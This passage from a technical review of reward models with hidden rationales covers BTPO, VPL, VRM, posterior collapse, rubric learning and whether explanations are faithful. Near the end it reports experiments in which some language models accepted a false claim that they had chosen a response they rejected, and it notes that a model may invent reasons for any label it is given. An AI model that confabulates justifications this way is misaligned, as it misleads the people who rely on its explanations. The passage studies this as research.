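| Average the scores, then compare | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) | 0.556 |
| Compare, then average the probabilities | ½ · 0.9/1.3 + ½ · 0.1/0.5 | 0.446 |

An exact identity connects the two. Write b for the Bradley–Terry probability after one particular pair of rationales. Then

S_A / (S_A + S_B) = E[ (s_A + s_B) · b ] / E[ s_A + s_B ]

The ratio of averages is thus a weighted average of the same probabilities, in which each pair of rationales is weighted by its total score, s_A + s_B. In the table, the pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 has a weight of 1.3, and the pair with 0.1 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.5, so the weighting raises the probability of preferring A. The two models agree if the total score is the same for every pair of rationales.

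The second row seems to suit human preferences better in some ways. If the two scores for A stand for two kinds of annotator, one that likes A and one that doesn't, then the second row is the share of annotators who would choose A. It is hard to see why those who like A should count 2.6 times as much as the others. An annotator who reads both outputs once and then chooses also seems closer to the second row than to a procedure with restarts. But people's standards usually affect their view of both outputs at once, and only a joint rationale like LatentRM's can represent that.

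Feng and colleagues' version has a practical advantage, though, because it gives each output a single number, S_A, that a developer can reuse in any comparison and use to rank any set of outputs consistently. Averaging Bradley–Terry probabilities over separate rationales can produce cycles, in which A is likely to beat B, B is likely to beat C, and C is likely to beat A.

### The gradient

BTPO minimises −log P(A ≻ B | x). Differentiating the two logarithms gives

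∇loss = −∇S_A / S_A + (∇S_A + ∇S_B) / (S_A + S_B)

The terms in ∇S_A combine into −S_B / (S_A (S_A + S_B)). Since ∇S/S = ∇log S, the whole expression simplifies to

∇loss = −[ S_B / (S_A + S_B) ] · ( ∇log S_A − ∇log S_B )

The factor in square brackets, which Feng and colleagues call the misalignment weight, is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. If the preferred output scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the weight is 0.1 and the pair hardly changes the model. If the scores are reversed, the weight is 0.9.

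Replacing S_A and S_B with averages over sampled rationales gives an estimate of this weight. The paper's formula for the estimate has the preferred output's scores in the numerator, but the exact gradient requires the rejected output's. As written, the formula would give a weight of 0.9 to the pair that the model already predicts well and 0.1 to the pair that it gets wrong. The formula presumably contains a misprint, because it contradicts the preceding equation and the authors' explanation that the weight emphasises undertrained pairs.

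What remains is ∇log S_A. The model's probabilities affect S_A in two ways, through the rationales that it writes and through the verdict that it reaches after each of them:

∇S_A = E[ s_A(z) · ( ∇log s_A(z) + ∇log P(z|A) ) ]

Here P(z|A) is the probability of writing rationale z about output A. Dividing by an estimate of S_A from n sampled rationales gives

∇log S_A ≈ Σ_i w_i · ( ∇log s_A(z_i) + ∇log P(z_i|A) ), where w_i = s_A(z_i) / Σ_j s_A(z_j)

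The weights w_i add up to 1, and each rationale's weight is proportional to how strongly that rationale supports the output. The same formula applies to B with the opposite sign.

In the original counterexample with four rationales for each output, suppose two of B's rationales lead to a score of 0.9 and two to 0.1. B's favorable rationales each have a weight of 0.45, and its unfavorable ones 0.05. A's four rationales each have a weight of 0.25, and the pair's weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The update mainly makes favorable rationales about B less probable, and makes "Yes" less probable after them.

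Feng and colleagues depart from this in their implementation, where they update the rationales with GRPO, using the w_i as rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is harmless here because the average is always 1/n, but it also divides by the standard deviation. For B's rationales, weights of 0.45 and 0.05 become +1 and −1 before the change of sign. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would give weights of 0.255 and 0.245, which would also become +1 and −1. A trivial difference between rationales therefore has as much effect as a large one, and nothing in the likelihood justifies this.

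### Bias from a few samples

Feng and colleagues describe their estimator as consistent, meaning it converges to the exact gradient as the number of samples grows. It is still biased for any fixed number of samples, because it divides by an estimate. Bornschein and Bengio's *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014), which Feng and colleagues cite as related work, explains the bias from its self-normalised weights in the same way and notes that both bias and variance fall with more samples.

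For output B in the counterexample, the favorable rationales should have 0.9 of the total weight when rationales are weighted by their scores. The bias is the difference between 0.9 and the average share they receive, which the table shows.

| Rationales sampled for B | Average weight on favorable ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| Exact value | 0.90 |

With one sample, the weight is always 1 regardless of the rationale, and on average the update doesn't change how the model writes rationales. BTPO uses four samples per output. *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019) shows that, in general, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples.

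More exact results exist for rewards that are either 0 or 1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the gradient over successful samples only. It shows that with N samples this is an unbiased estimate for a different objective, a series for the log-likelihood cut off after N terms. *SERA* (2026) considers a version that also subtracts the average reward and finds that its expected gradient is the true one multiplied by

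1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)

where p is the probability of success. With four samples, this factor is 0.875 if p is 0.5 but only 0.27 if p is 0.1. *SERA* responds by giving more of a fixed sampling budget to the prompts on which the model rarely succeeds.

BTPO's scores are probabilities and seldom reach 0 or 1, so its bias should be milder, but the extreme case still indicates the direction of that bias. Suppose the model approves of the preferred output after 10% of its rationales and of the rejected output after 50%. Using four samples would shrink the push to raise A to about a quarter of its proper size but leave most of the push to lower B. On exactly the pairs it gets wrong, the model would learn what is wrong with rejected outputs faster than what is right about preferred ones.

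### Results on three datasets

Feng and colleagues trained BTPO separately on three datasets:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness: 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 1,000 for testing.
- Instruction following: 14,407 pairs from a dataset of complex instructions, with 784 for testing.
- Mathematics: 16,252 pairs of solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, with 841 for testing.

The experiments used four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3. None was fine-tuned on example critiques beforehand. At test time, each model wrote one rationale per output, always choosing the most probable next token, so the test measured the score after one typical rationale rather than the average S_A that training optimises.

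The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. GRAM is a pairwise model that names a winner without reasoning.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| GRAM | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, both outputs in one prompt | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| GRPO, separate rationales | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
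| BTPO, main text | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |
| BTPO, appendix | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 |

The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for BTPO. The main text reports 61.4 and 85.4, but the appendix lists 61.4 for Llama3.2-3B on instruction following and 85.4 for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, so the main text may have taken both from the wrong rows. BTPO ranks first under both sets of figures.

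Its lead over GRPO is very large in mathematics, but the GRPO models barely beat guessing there. Feng and colleagues raise any accuracy below 50% to 50% because they attribute such scores mostly to formatting errors, so some of these baselines may have failed to produce usable verdicts. To rule out a lack of prior training as the cause, they also tested RM-R1, a published judge made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7%, 52.2% and 55.0%, and further training on their datasets changed only the last figure, to 55.9%.

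They conclude that earlier generative models failed because they neglected preference modelling. That seems too broad, because Feng and colleagues tested small models with greedy decoding and no majority voting, and Mahan and colleagues' generative judge did well on reasoning problems that included mathematics.

The comparison with the scalar model is more informative because that baseline clearly works. The next table uses the appendix's figures to show BTPO's lead over the scalar model in percentage points.

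| Base model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.4 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

All twelve differences favor BTPO. Each accuracy has a standard error of between 1 and 2 points, so most of the smaller leads could individually be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all twelve, although the results aren't independent because the four models share the same test pairs. The lead is largest in mathematics, where working through a solution can expose a definite error. In one of the paper's examples, the model simplifies √242 itself, gets 11√2, and rejects an answer of 22.

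### What the ablation tests

Feng and colleagues ran two more experiments on Llama3.2-3B. In one, the untrained model wrote rationales in advance, and a scalar model learned to score outputs with those rationales attached. In the other, they removed the misalignment weight from BTPO so every pair counted equally.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
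| Scalar Bradley–Terry | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar, with untrained rationales | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

Untrained rationales improve the scalar model by at most one point. BTPO adds another 1.4 to 3.5 points, which suggests that training the rationales helps, although BTPO also computes its scores differently.

Removing the weight lowers performance by 11.4 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 19.5 in mathematics. Without it, training maximises log S_A − log S_B, which has no upper limit. The model can keep improving this objective by lowering a rejected output's score from 0.01 to 0.0001, even though it already ranks that pair correctly. Such pairs then compete in training with the pairs it still gets wrong.

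But an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has the same weight in its gradient, so the weight isn't specific to a ratio of averages. LatentRM's scorer has it too, and its updates shrink as it assigns more probability to the right order. The ablation is good evidence for using a Bradley–Terry likelihood instead of treating all pairs alike. It doesn't test whether the average belongs inside or outside the ratio, which is the point on which Feng and colleagues reject Jensen's inequality.

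Testing that would take only a small change to BTPO. It already samples four rationales for each output, giving sixteen pairings per comparison. Averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over those pairings would give the model that has a valid bound, using the same rationales and scores and almost no extra computation. Feng and colleagues don't report this version, and neither they nor Lee and colleagues compare BTPO with LatentRM.

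## Can the hidden explanation be something other than text?

Text is easy to read but awkward to use as a latent variable, because the KL term has to be estimated from samples and one can't differentiate through the choice of words. Some researchers therefore replace the rationale with numbers, such as a vector that describes a user or a set of weights over objectives. Others keep the text but share one list of criteria across all comparisons. The numerical methods still maximise a prediction term minus a KL term, but the main method for shared criteria does not use a likelihood.

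### A vector for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, start from the fact that people want different things. If half of all users like detailed answers and half like concise ones, a single score per answer averages the two groups and suits neither. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), gives each user a hidden vector z, and the score of an output depends on both the output and the vector:

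P(A ≻ B | x, z) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

One choice reveals little about a person, so VPL infers z from several. Suppose each user picks their preferred style 80% of the time. One choice of a detailed answer raises the probability that the user prefers detail from 0.50 to 0.80, and three such choices raise it to 0.98.

Let D stand for a user's n recorded choices. The bound on their joint log-probability is

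log P(y_1, …, y_n | x_1, …, x_n) ≥ E_q[ Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, z) ] − KL( q(z|D) ‖ P(z) )

Each user has one KL term, however many choices they made. The encoder, the network that computes the approximate posterior q(z|D), receives each pair with the preferred output marked, so q depends on the labels. In the language experiments, a language model turns every output into a list of numbers. The encoder combines these lists across a user's choices and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of z. A new user has to make a few choices before the model can personalise anything.

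The prior P(z) and the posterior q are both Gaussian, which solves two problems that text creates. First, the KL term has an exact formula. With a standard normal prior, it is

KL = ½ · Σ_j ( μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1 )

A coordinate with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 0.82 nats, and one that matches the prior adds nothing. Computing these amounts requires no sampling.

Second, one can write a sample as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. All the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the encoder. A small change in μ moves z by the same amount, so the gradient passes from the predicted preference through z to the encoder. LatentRM, by contrast, needs a policy gradient. (The prediction term still needs samples of z, and the true posterior may not be Gaussian, so a gap remains.)

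The Gaussian also shows how uncertain the model is about a user. Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to pick the questions that would reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this method needed half as many questions as random selection to perform equally well.

Their language experiments used simulated users. In UltraFeedback-P-2, one user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one, as scored by GPT-4. The researchers removed the pairs on which the two users agree, so a single score can't do better than chance. With the small language model GPT-2, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 49.8% accuracy and VPL reached 74.7%. With four simulated users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. VPL also remained more accurate when the researchers flipped a quarter of the choices that described a user at test time.

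However, the paper lists a KL weight of zero for UltraFeedback-P. In the exact bound, the weight is 1 if the log-probabilities are summed, or 1/8 if they are averaged over eight choices. Without the KL term, the objective isn't a lower bound, and nothing keeps q near the prior. The UltraFeedback-P results support learning a vector from a user's choices, but they don't test variational inference.

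### Weights over objectives

VRM, the model by Liu and colleagues that averages over separate vectors for the two outputs, also has a hidden variable that the outputs share. Its generative story is meant to follow how a person judges:

1. The request determines a set of weights w over objectives, such as safety or helpfulness.
2. Each output has a vector of semantic features, z_A or z_B, for qualities such as coherence.
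3. A network computes the scores r(w, z_A) and r(w, z_B), and the Bradley–Terry rule turns their difference into a probability.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so Liu and colleagues model them with a Dirichlet distribution rather than a Gaussian. Its density is proportional to Π_k w_k^(α_k − 1), and the average weight on objective k is α_k / Σ_j α_j. With four objectives and every α equal to 1, all possible weightings are equally likely. Increasing the first α to 5 raises the first objective's average weight from 0.25 to 0.625. The KL divergence between two Dirichlet distributions has an exact formula, and the divergence of this new distribution from the uniform one is 1.52 nats.

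The bound for a pair in which A is preferred has four parts:

E_q[ log σ( r(w, z_A) − r(w, z_B) ) ] − KL( q(w) ‖ P(w) ) − KL( q(z_A) ‖ P(z_A) ) − KL( q(z_B) ‖ P(z_B) )

Neither encoder receives the preference label. The encoder for w takes only the request, and the encoder for the features takes the request and one output. VRM can therefore use the same encoders after training, when there is no label. The label still affects the weights through an extra loss, which pulls w towards the objectives on which the preferred output scored highest. That target can be misleading. If both outputs are very honest and the preferred one is better only in helpfulness, the target puts most of the weight on honesty, which didn't decide the choice.

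A deeper problem is that the priors are the same for every comparison, and the score depends only on w and the features. Averaged over these priors, the two outputs are interchangeable, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the texts contain. The evidence lower bound therefore can't exceed log 0.5, or about −0.693. If q makes the recorded choice 92% probable, the three KL terms must add up to at least 0.61 nats. A model that gives every output the same score and keeps q equal to the prior already reaches this bound's maximum.

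VRM evidently didn't end up there in training. It predicts well because, when used, it takes w and the features from its encoders, not from the priors. Its objective is better understood as an ordinary prediction loss with a penalty on how much the encoders extract from the text. A prior that depended on the comparison, as P(z|x) does for text, would avoid the problem.

Liu and colleagues trained VRM from a 4-billion-parameter base model on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They report 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned version of that dataset, compared with 89.0% for a standard reward model. In RewardBench's safety category, VRM's accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 76.7%. Chatbots trained with VRM won 65.5% and 84.0% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 55.3% and 60.4% for those trained with the standard model, though one VRM chatbot did slightly worse on a length-corrected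 test.

Removing the extra loss on w hardly changed accuracy. Liu and colleagues say the loss's main benefit is interpretability, because it ties each weight to a named objective. No experiment tests the same network without the sampling and the KL terms, so it isn't clear how much the latent variables contribute.

### When the latent variable stops mattering

A hidden vector can fail through posterior collapse, in which it carries no information and the rest of the model ignores it. Kim and Kim (2026) found this failure in VPL when they retrained it on newer language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

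In a plot of the users' vectors from a simple dataset about pets, users who prefer dogs and users who prefer cats formed separate groups with the smaller model. On UltraFeedback-P, the different types of users merged into one cloud. Replacing a user's vector with random noise from the prior then made almost no difference to the predicted probability of that user's choices.

Kim and Kim also built an imaginary opposite for each user by reversing every choice. If the encoder works, two people who disagree about everything should get different vectors. In the healthy run on the pets data, the opposite's mean was roughly the negative of the user's, while the variance stayed the same. In a collapsed run, reversing the choices changed neither.

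The scorer may ignore the latent vector z for two reasons. Noisy choices about long texts are hard to compress into a vector, so the scorer learns early not to rely on it. The scorer also receives the outputs and can predict many choices from those alone. Once the scorer ignores z, setting q to the prior leaves no gap between the bound and the log likelihood, so a tight bound is not evidence that z explains anything.

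Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), has three parts. The first is a guidance loss that makes opposite users' means point in opposite directions:

½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ_opposite)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_opposite))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η is a small constant. The loss on the means is 0 for perfect opposites and 1 for identical vectors. The second part is a normalizing flow, a series of invertible steps that turn the Gaussian into a more complicated distribution while keeping its density computable. The flow shifts the vector using what changes under the swap and rescales it using what stays the same. The third part lets the vector rescale the numbers that represent each output, so the vector's influence can vary between users.

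The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Active" is the percentage of the vector's coordinates whose mean varies noticeably between users.

| Model and number of user types | Bradley–Terry | VPL | VPL active | SPL | SPL active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, two types | 62.3 | 62.4 | 88 | 63.3 | 93 |
| 3B, four types | 57.1 | 57.0 | 0 | 61.6 | 82 |
| 8B, two types | 62.6 | 62.7 | 91 | 63.7 | 97 |
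| 8B, four types | 57.4 | 57.1 | 0 | 62.2 | 96 |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every KL weight that Kim and Kim tried, and SPL gained about five points. With two types, VPL's vector was active but improved accuracy by only 0.1 points over a model with no vector. A vector's coordinates can evidently vary between users without helping to predict their choices. This version of the data also differs from Poddar and colleagues', because the Bradley–Terry model reached 62% here, while a single score stayed at chance on theirs.

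These results don't fit well with the usual explanation for posterior collapse, a strong KL penalty. With two types, the smallest weight tested, 0.0000003, left no coordinates active in either model, while a weight ten times larger left about 90% of them active.

Adding only the guidance loss to VPL left the 8B model completely collapsed. In the 3B model, it made 46% of the coordinates active and raised the score by half a point. Removing the loss from the full system lowered the score by only 0.1 points for the 8B model, but by about three for the 3B model. Most of the benefit seems to need the flow, which also uses the reversed choices. The loss also encourages the vector to record tastes that all users share, because if everyone prefers a coherent answer to nonsense, the imaginary opposite user prefers nonsense.

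Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, report a similar collapse when each user's data stay on a separate device. They blame the small number of choices per device and replace the standard normal prior with a mixture of other users' posteriors. With ten devices and a small model, this and other changes raised the win rate for helpfulness from 62.2% to 66.5%. Plain VPL beat the best method without personalisation by 13 points, so its collapse can't have been complete.

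### The same failure in text

For written rationales, posterior collapse would mean that the judge's verdict doesn't depend on the critique. The critiques could still be fluent and specific, because they come from a language model that was given the outputs. LatentRM could collapse this way because its scorer receives the outputs along with the critique. Its KL term is zero by design, so it can't be used to detect the collapse.

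Kim and Kim's noise test carries over easily. One would give the judge a critique of a different comparison and measure how far the probability of the recorded preference falls. If it hardly falls, the judge's prediction barely depends on the critique. In the swap test, one would tell the explainer that the other output won. An explainer that ignores the label would write the same critique, but one that argues the opposite case may be inventing reasons for whichever output it is told won.

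A remedy from Koo and colleagues might also work with text. In their system, the user's vector adjusts the verdict of a frozen language model. For one model whose own verdicts were strong, they hid those verdicts at random on half of the training steps, so that the prediction depended on the vector alone. With text, one could hide the outputs on some steps so that the judge has to rely on the critique. But without the outputs to check, the judge would have to treat every claim in the critique as true, as PARROT's filter does.

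### One list of criteria for every comparison

A rubric that covers a whole dataset is still text, but the comparisons share it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, a paper first released as *Auto-Rubric*, infer such a list from preferences without training any model. They begin with the set of criteria R that makes the recorded choices most probable:

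R* = argmax_R Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, R)

They then replace the log-probability with a count of correct verdicts, because their judge, a prompted language model, returns a winner and not a calibrated probability:

R* ≈ argmax_R Σ_i 1[ the judge using R picks y_i ]

This step no longer uses a likelihood, so there is no ELBO. As with PARROT's filter, a barely correct verdict counts as much as a certain one. If 70% of people choose A, a rubric that always picks A gets the highest possible accuracy, and nothing indicates that people disagree. The result is a single chosen list, with no prior or posterior over rubrics.

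The search has two stages. In the first, a language model receives one labelled pair and writes criteria that explain the choice. The judge applies them, and if it picks the wrong output, the language model revises them, up to ten times. This resembles preference anchoring followed by a consistency filter, except that a failed explanation gets another chance. In the second stage, an algorithm selects a varied subset from the pool. It represents each criterion as a vector and adds whichever one most increases

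½ · log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² · |R|) )

where E holds the vectors of the selected criteria, |R| is their number and ε is a constant, set to 0.5. For vectors of length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the score at 0.80, and adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10.

The second stage uses no labels, so the final list isn't the one with the highest accuracy, despite the formula above. This stage may even favor bad criteria. An eccentric rule that explains one mislabelled pair is unlike everything else in the pool, which makes the algorithm more likely to select it. Xie and colleagues measure how often each criterion is right on held-out pairs and how much it adds to the list, but they use these measures only to analyse the finished rubric.

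The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria that Xie and colleagues grouped under five headings. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the rubric raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. They conclude that preferences can be compressed into very little data. But the judge already had much of its ability without the rubric. Its average score on four benchmarks was 81.8%, compared with 82.0% for the trained model. The rubric raised this to 84.6%, and an earlier method for extracting principles from preferences reached 84.5%.

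Rubrics from human labels also worked about as well as rubrics from GPT-4's labels (84.6% and 84.4%), so the rubrics probably contain general advice on judging answers more than anything particular to the annotators.

A method can use shared criteria and still keep the likelihood. In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) put one rubric in front of both outputs during training and keep the usual direct preference optimisation loss. The model edits the rubric after reviewing its own failures, rather than inferring it from choices. The edit they tested had mixed effects.

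### Readability, computation and evidence

| Hidden explanation | Readable | Bound | Choices behind each explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for each comparison | Yes | Estimated from samples | One |
| VPL's user vector | No | Exact KL term, often with little or no weight | Usually two to eight by one user |
| VRM's weights and features | Only the weights, if tied to named objectives | Exact KL terms, but never above log 0.5 | One, through the training loss only |
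| Shared rubric | Yes | None | One for each criterion, 70 for the list |

The last column matters most for inference. If the model gives both outputs an equal chance, the posterior can move at most 0.69 nats from the prior after one choice and 5.5 nats after eight. We can therefore infer a user's general taste much more precisely than the reason for any single choice, provided that choices can identify that taste at all. But a general taste is a different kind of explanation. A vector for someone who likes concise answers predicts many of that person's choices, but we can't use it to determine whether brevity or a factual error decided a particular one.

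## Does a better bound mean a truer explanation?

The ELBO measures how well a model and its rationales account for the recorded choices, but not whether those rationales are the reasons people made them. A model can reach the best possible bound for its predictions even if its rationales explain nothing.

### A restated label scores as well as a reason

Take any ordinary classifier that gives output A a probability c of being preferred. We can turn it into a latent-variable model with two possible rationales. The model writes "A is better" with probability c and "B is better" with probability 1 − c, and then always prefers the output it has just named. Suppose the recorded choice is A. The true posterior puts all its probability on "A is better", so let q do the same. Then

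prediction term = log P(A ≻ B | x, "A is better") = log 1 = 0

KL term = 1 · log(1/c) = −log c

ELBO = 0 − (−log c) = log c

This is exactly the classifier's own log-probability. The bound has no gap, and the rationale has added nothing.

In the oxygen example, a model that writes "the first answer is better" 60% of the time has an ELBO of log 0.60 = −0.511. With the exact posterior as q, the ELBO for the three real reasons (capitals, respiration and science) is also −0.511, the highest value possible with those priors and likelihoods. With the prior as q, it is −0.846, so comparing bounds would clearly favor the sentence that only restates the label. Models that restate labels have this advantage because a posterior over two short sentences is trivial to compute, while one over long texts is hard to approximate.

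The KL term penalises a restated label heavily only when the model rarely writes one unprompted. If the training text restates labels, fine-tuning makes such restatements common, and the penalty can fall as low as −log c.

### Choices don't determine reasons

Restated labels are an extreme case of a general problem. Even with unlimited annotators, preference data can only tell us P(y|x), the share of people who would make each choice, and many sets of rationales give the same share. Suppose a second model of the oxygen pair never mentions capitals or respiration. It writes "the first answer is shorter" 75% of the time, which gives the label a likelihood of 0.75, and "the second answer explains more" 25% of the time, which gives it a likelihood of 0.15. The total is 0.5625 + 0.0375 = 0.60, as before.

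More comparisons wouldn't help, as a short proof shows. Let π be any rule that shuffles the rationales, so that each text takes the place of exactly one text. Define a new model by

P′(z|x) = P(π(z)|x) and P′(y|x,z) = P(y|x,π(z))

The sum over rationales contains the same products in a different order, so P′(y|x) = P(y|x) for every comparison. If we shuffle q in the same way, the prediction term and the KL term don't change either. So a model would have the same ELBO on any dataset if it wrote "capitals" wherever the original wrote "respiration" and predicted the same preference from it.

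Real training runs show a milder version of this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained generative reward models with two kinds of reward. One depended only on the verdict, and the other also required the model's reasons to match those written by annotators. Verdict rewards were almost identical in the two runs throughout training, but the verdict-only model's score for its reasons ended about 24% lower.

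### What narrows the options

The pretrained language model is the strongest protection against arbitrary codes, because a model trained on ordinary English will hardly ever write "capitals" to mean respiration. It helps much less in choosing between two sensible reasons that both predict the label, because it reflects the model's tendencies rather than the annotator's. Preference training can also weaken this prior. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' verdict-only run, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

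A required format is weaker. PARROT's four headings and LatentRM's rubric, evaluations and scores rule out a one-sentence critique, but a model can restate its verdict under every heading. Headings alone may even do harm. Tapwal and colleagues padded one of two summaries with redundant text and measured how far judges' choices moved towards it. Judges with no set criteria moved by 4–11 percentage points, and judges told to consider four criteria moved by 9–14. Judges that had to quote evidence first, and score only from that, moved by at most 2. The results have no confidence intervals, so the difference between the first two groups could be noise.

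Reusing criteria across comparisons is the only one of these constraints that lets us use the choices to tell rival reasons apart. Suppose one rule favors answers that follow formatting instructions, another favors short answers, and each gives a 90% chance to the answer it favors. The oxygen pair can't separate them, because its first answer satisfies both. But if the rules conflict on three other pairs and the person follows the formatting rule each time, its odds against the other rule rise by a factor of 9³ = 729. This works only if the dataset contains such conflicts, and it identifies a general taste rather than the reason for one choice.

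### Three standards for an explanation

A rationale can be good in at least three ways:

- **Predictive sufficiency**: someone who has the comparison and the rationale can predict the choice.
- **Faithfulness**: the rationale describes what actually moved the model to its verdict.
- **Human agreement**: the rationale gives the person's own reason.

Suppose an annotator rejected the second oxygen answer because of its biology, while a reward model rejected it for its length and wrote a critique about capital letters. The critique is sufficient to predict the preference, but it is not faithful to the model's reason and does not give the annotator's. The prediction term rewards only sufficiency, the standard Wang and colleagues adopted in *RationalRewards*.

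### Do models give the reasons that people give?

Wang, Liu and colleagues directly measured how well models' reasons agree with humans' reasons. They took comparisons from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had justified their choices, and had GPT-5 split each justification into separate, specific reasons. They kept the comparisons with three to seven reasons. Each tested model then listed five reasons, and another language model matched the two lists one to one. The score is the share of human reasons that the tested model recovered.

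The best of 19 recent models recovered only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini predicted the human choices about equally well, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost half of o3's. In one comparison, a user had asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotator noted that response A left out the product name and exceeded the limit. Both models correctly preferred response B. While o3 found both faults in A, o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, which promised advertisements under 100 characters, without checking the length of A's.

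It is hard to know how bad 40% is without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons a second annotator would list. The limit of five reasons also lowers the score whenever the annotator gave six or seven.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found the same mismatch when they compared model judges' critiques with human ones. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. On mathematics problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, which is only two for a judge. However, their measure counts a critique as flawed if it differs too much from the human one, so it would also penalise a sound objection that the annotator hadn't mentioned.

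In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on verdicts alone reduced the share of human reasons the model recovered from 25% to 21%. When they multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching human reasons, the share rose to 37%. On creative writing, with different annotators, it rose only from 24% to 25%. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to write.

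### Are people's stated reasons their real ones?

Using human explanations as the standard assumes that people know why they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected and asks them to explain why they chose it. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half of the choices, a new page showed a response as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. On four of these ten pages, it was the response they had rejected.

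Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. Their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. One person had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised the displayed answer for its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in that answer.

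Wu places this in a long line of psychological research. In a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, people immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers preferred the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they described differences in quality that didn't exist.

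These results don't show that people invent all their reasons. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many pairs were probably close calls, and they could see only one response when they wrote their explanations. Some also seem to have known more than they reported. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some who hadn't objected still wrote explanations that fit the response they originally chose. This unreported awareness suggests that some people still remembered their original reason, though Wu argues that it makes no difference to training because annotation platforms don't record it.

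The experiment shows that a person's fluent, specific explanation doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the choice. Annotators who write with both responses in view may report their reasons more accurately, but nobody can check those reports against the real cause. A model that recovers more of their stated reasons is better at detecting what careful readers mention, which is valuable but not quite the same as identifying why they chose.

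Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected, and asked them to elaborate. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4–33% of the time. Much of this resistance came from the models rereading their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still detected nearly every false statement. The risk in preference anchoring is that a model that will defend either response on request can supply a plausible rationale for any label.

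### When the explanation gives away the answer

If a critique ends with "so A is better", a reader can predict the verdict without learning anything from the rest. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate the two effects. They trained a second model, the simulator, to predict a first model's answer ŷ. The simulator made one prediction from the question x and the explanation z together, one from x alone and one from z alone. If z alone was enough, they counted the explanation as leaking. The score is

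LAS = ½ · (gain among non-leaking explanations + gain among leaking explanations)

where each gain is the simulator's accuracy with x and z minus its accuracy with x alone.

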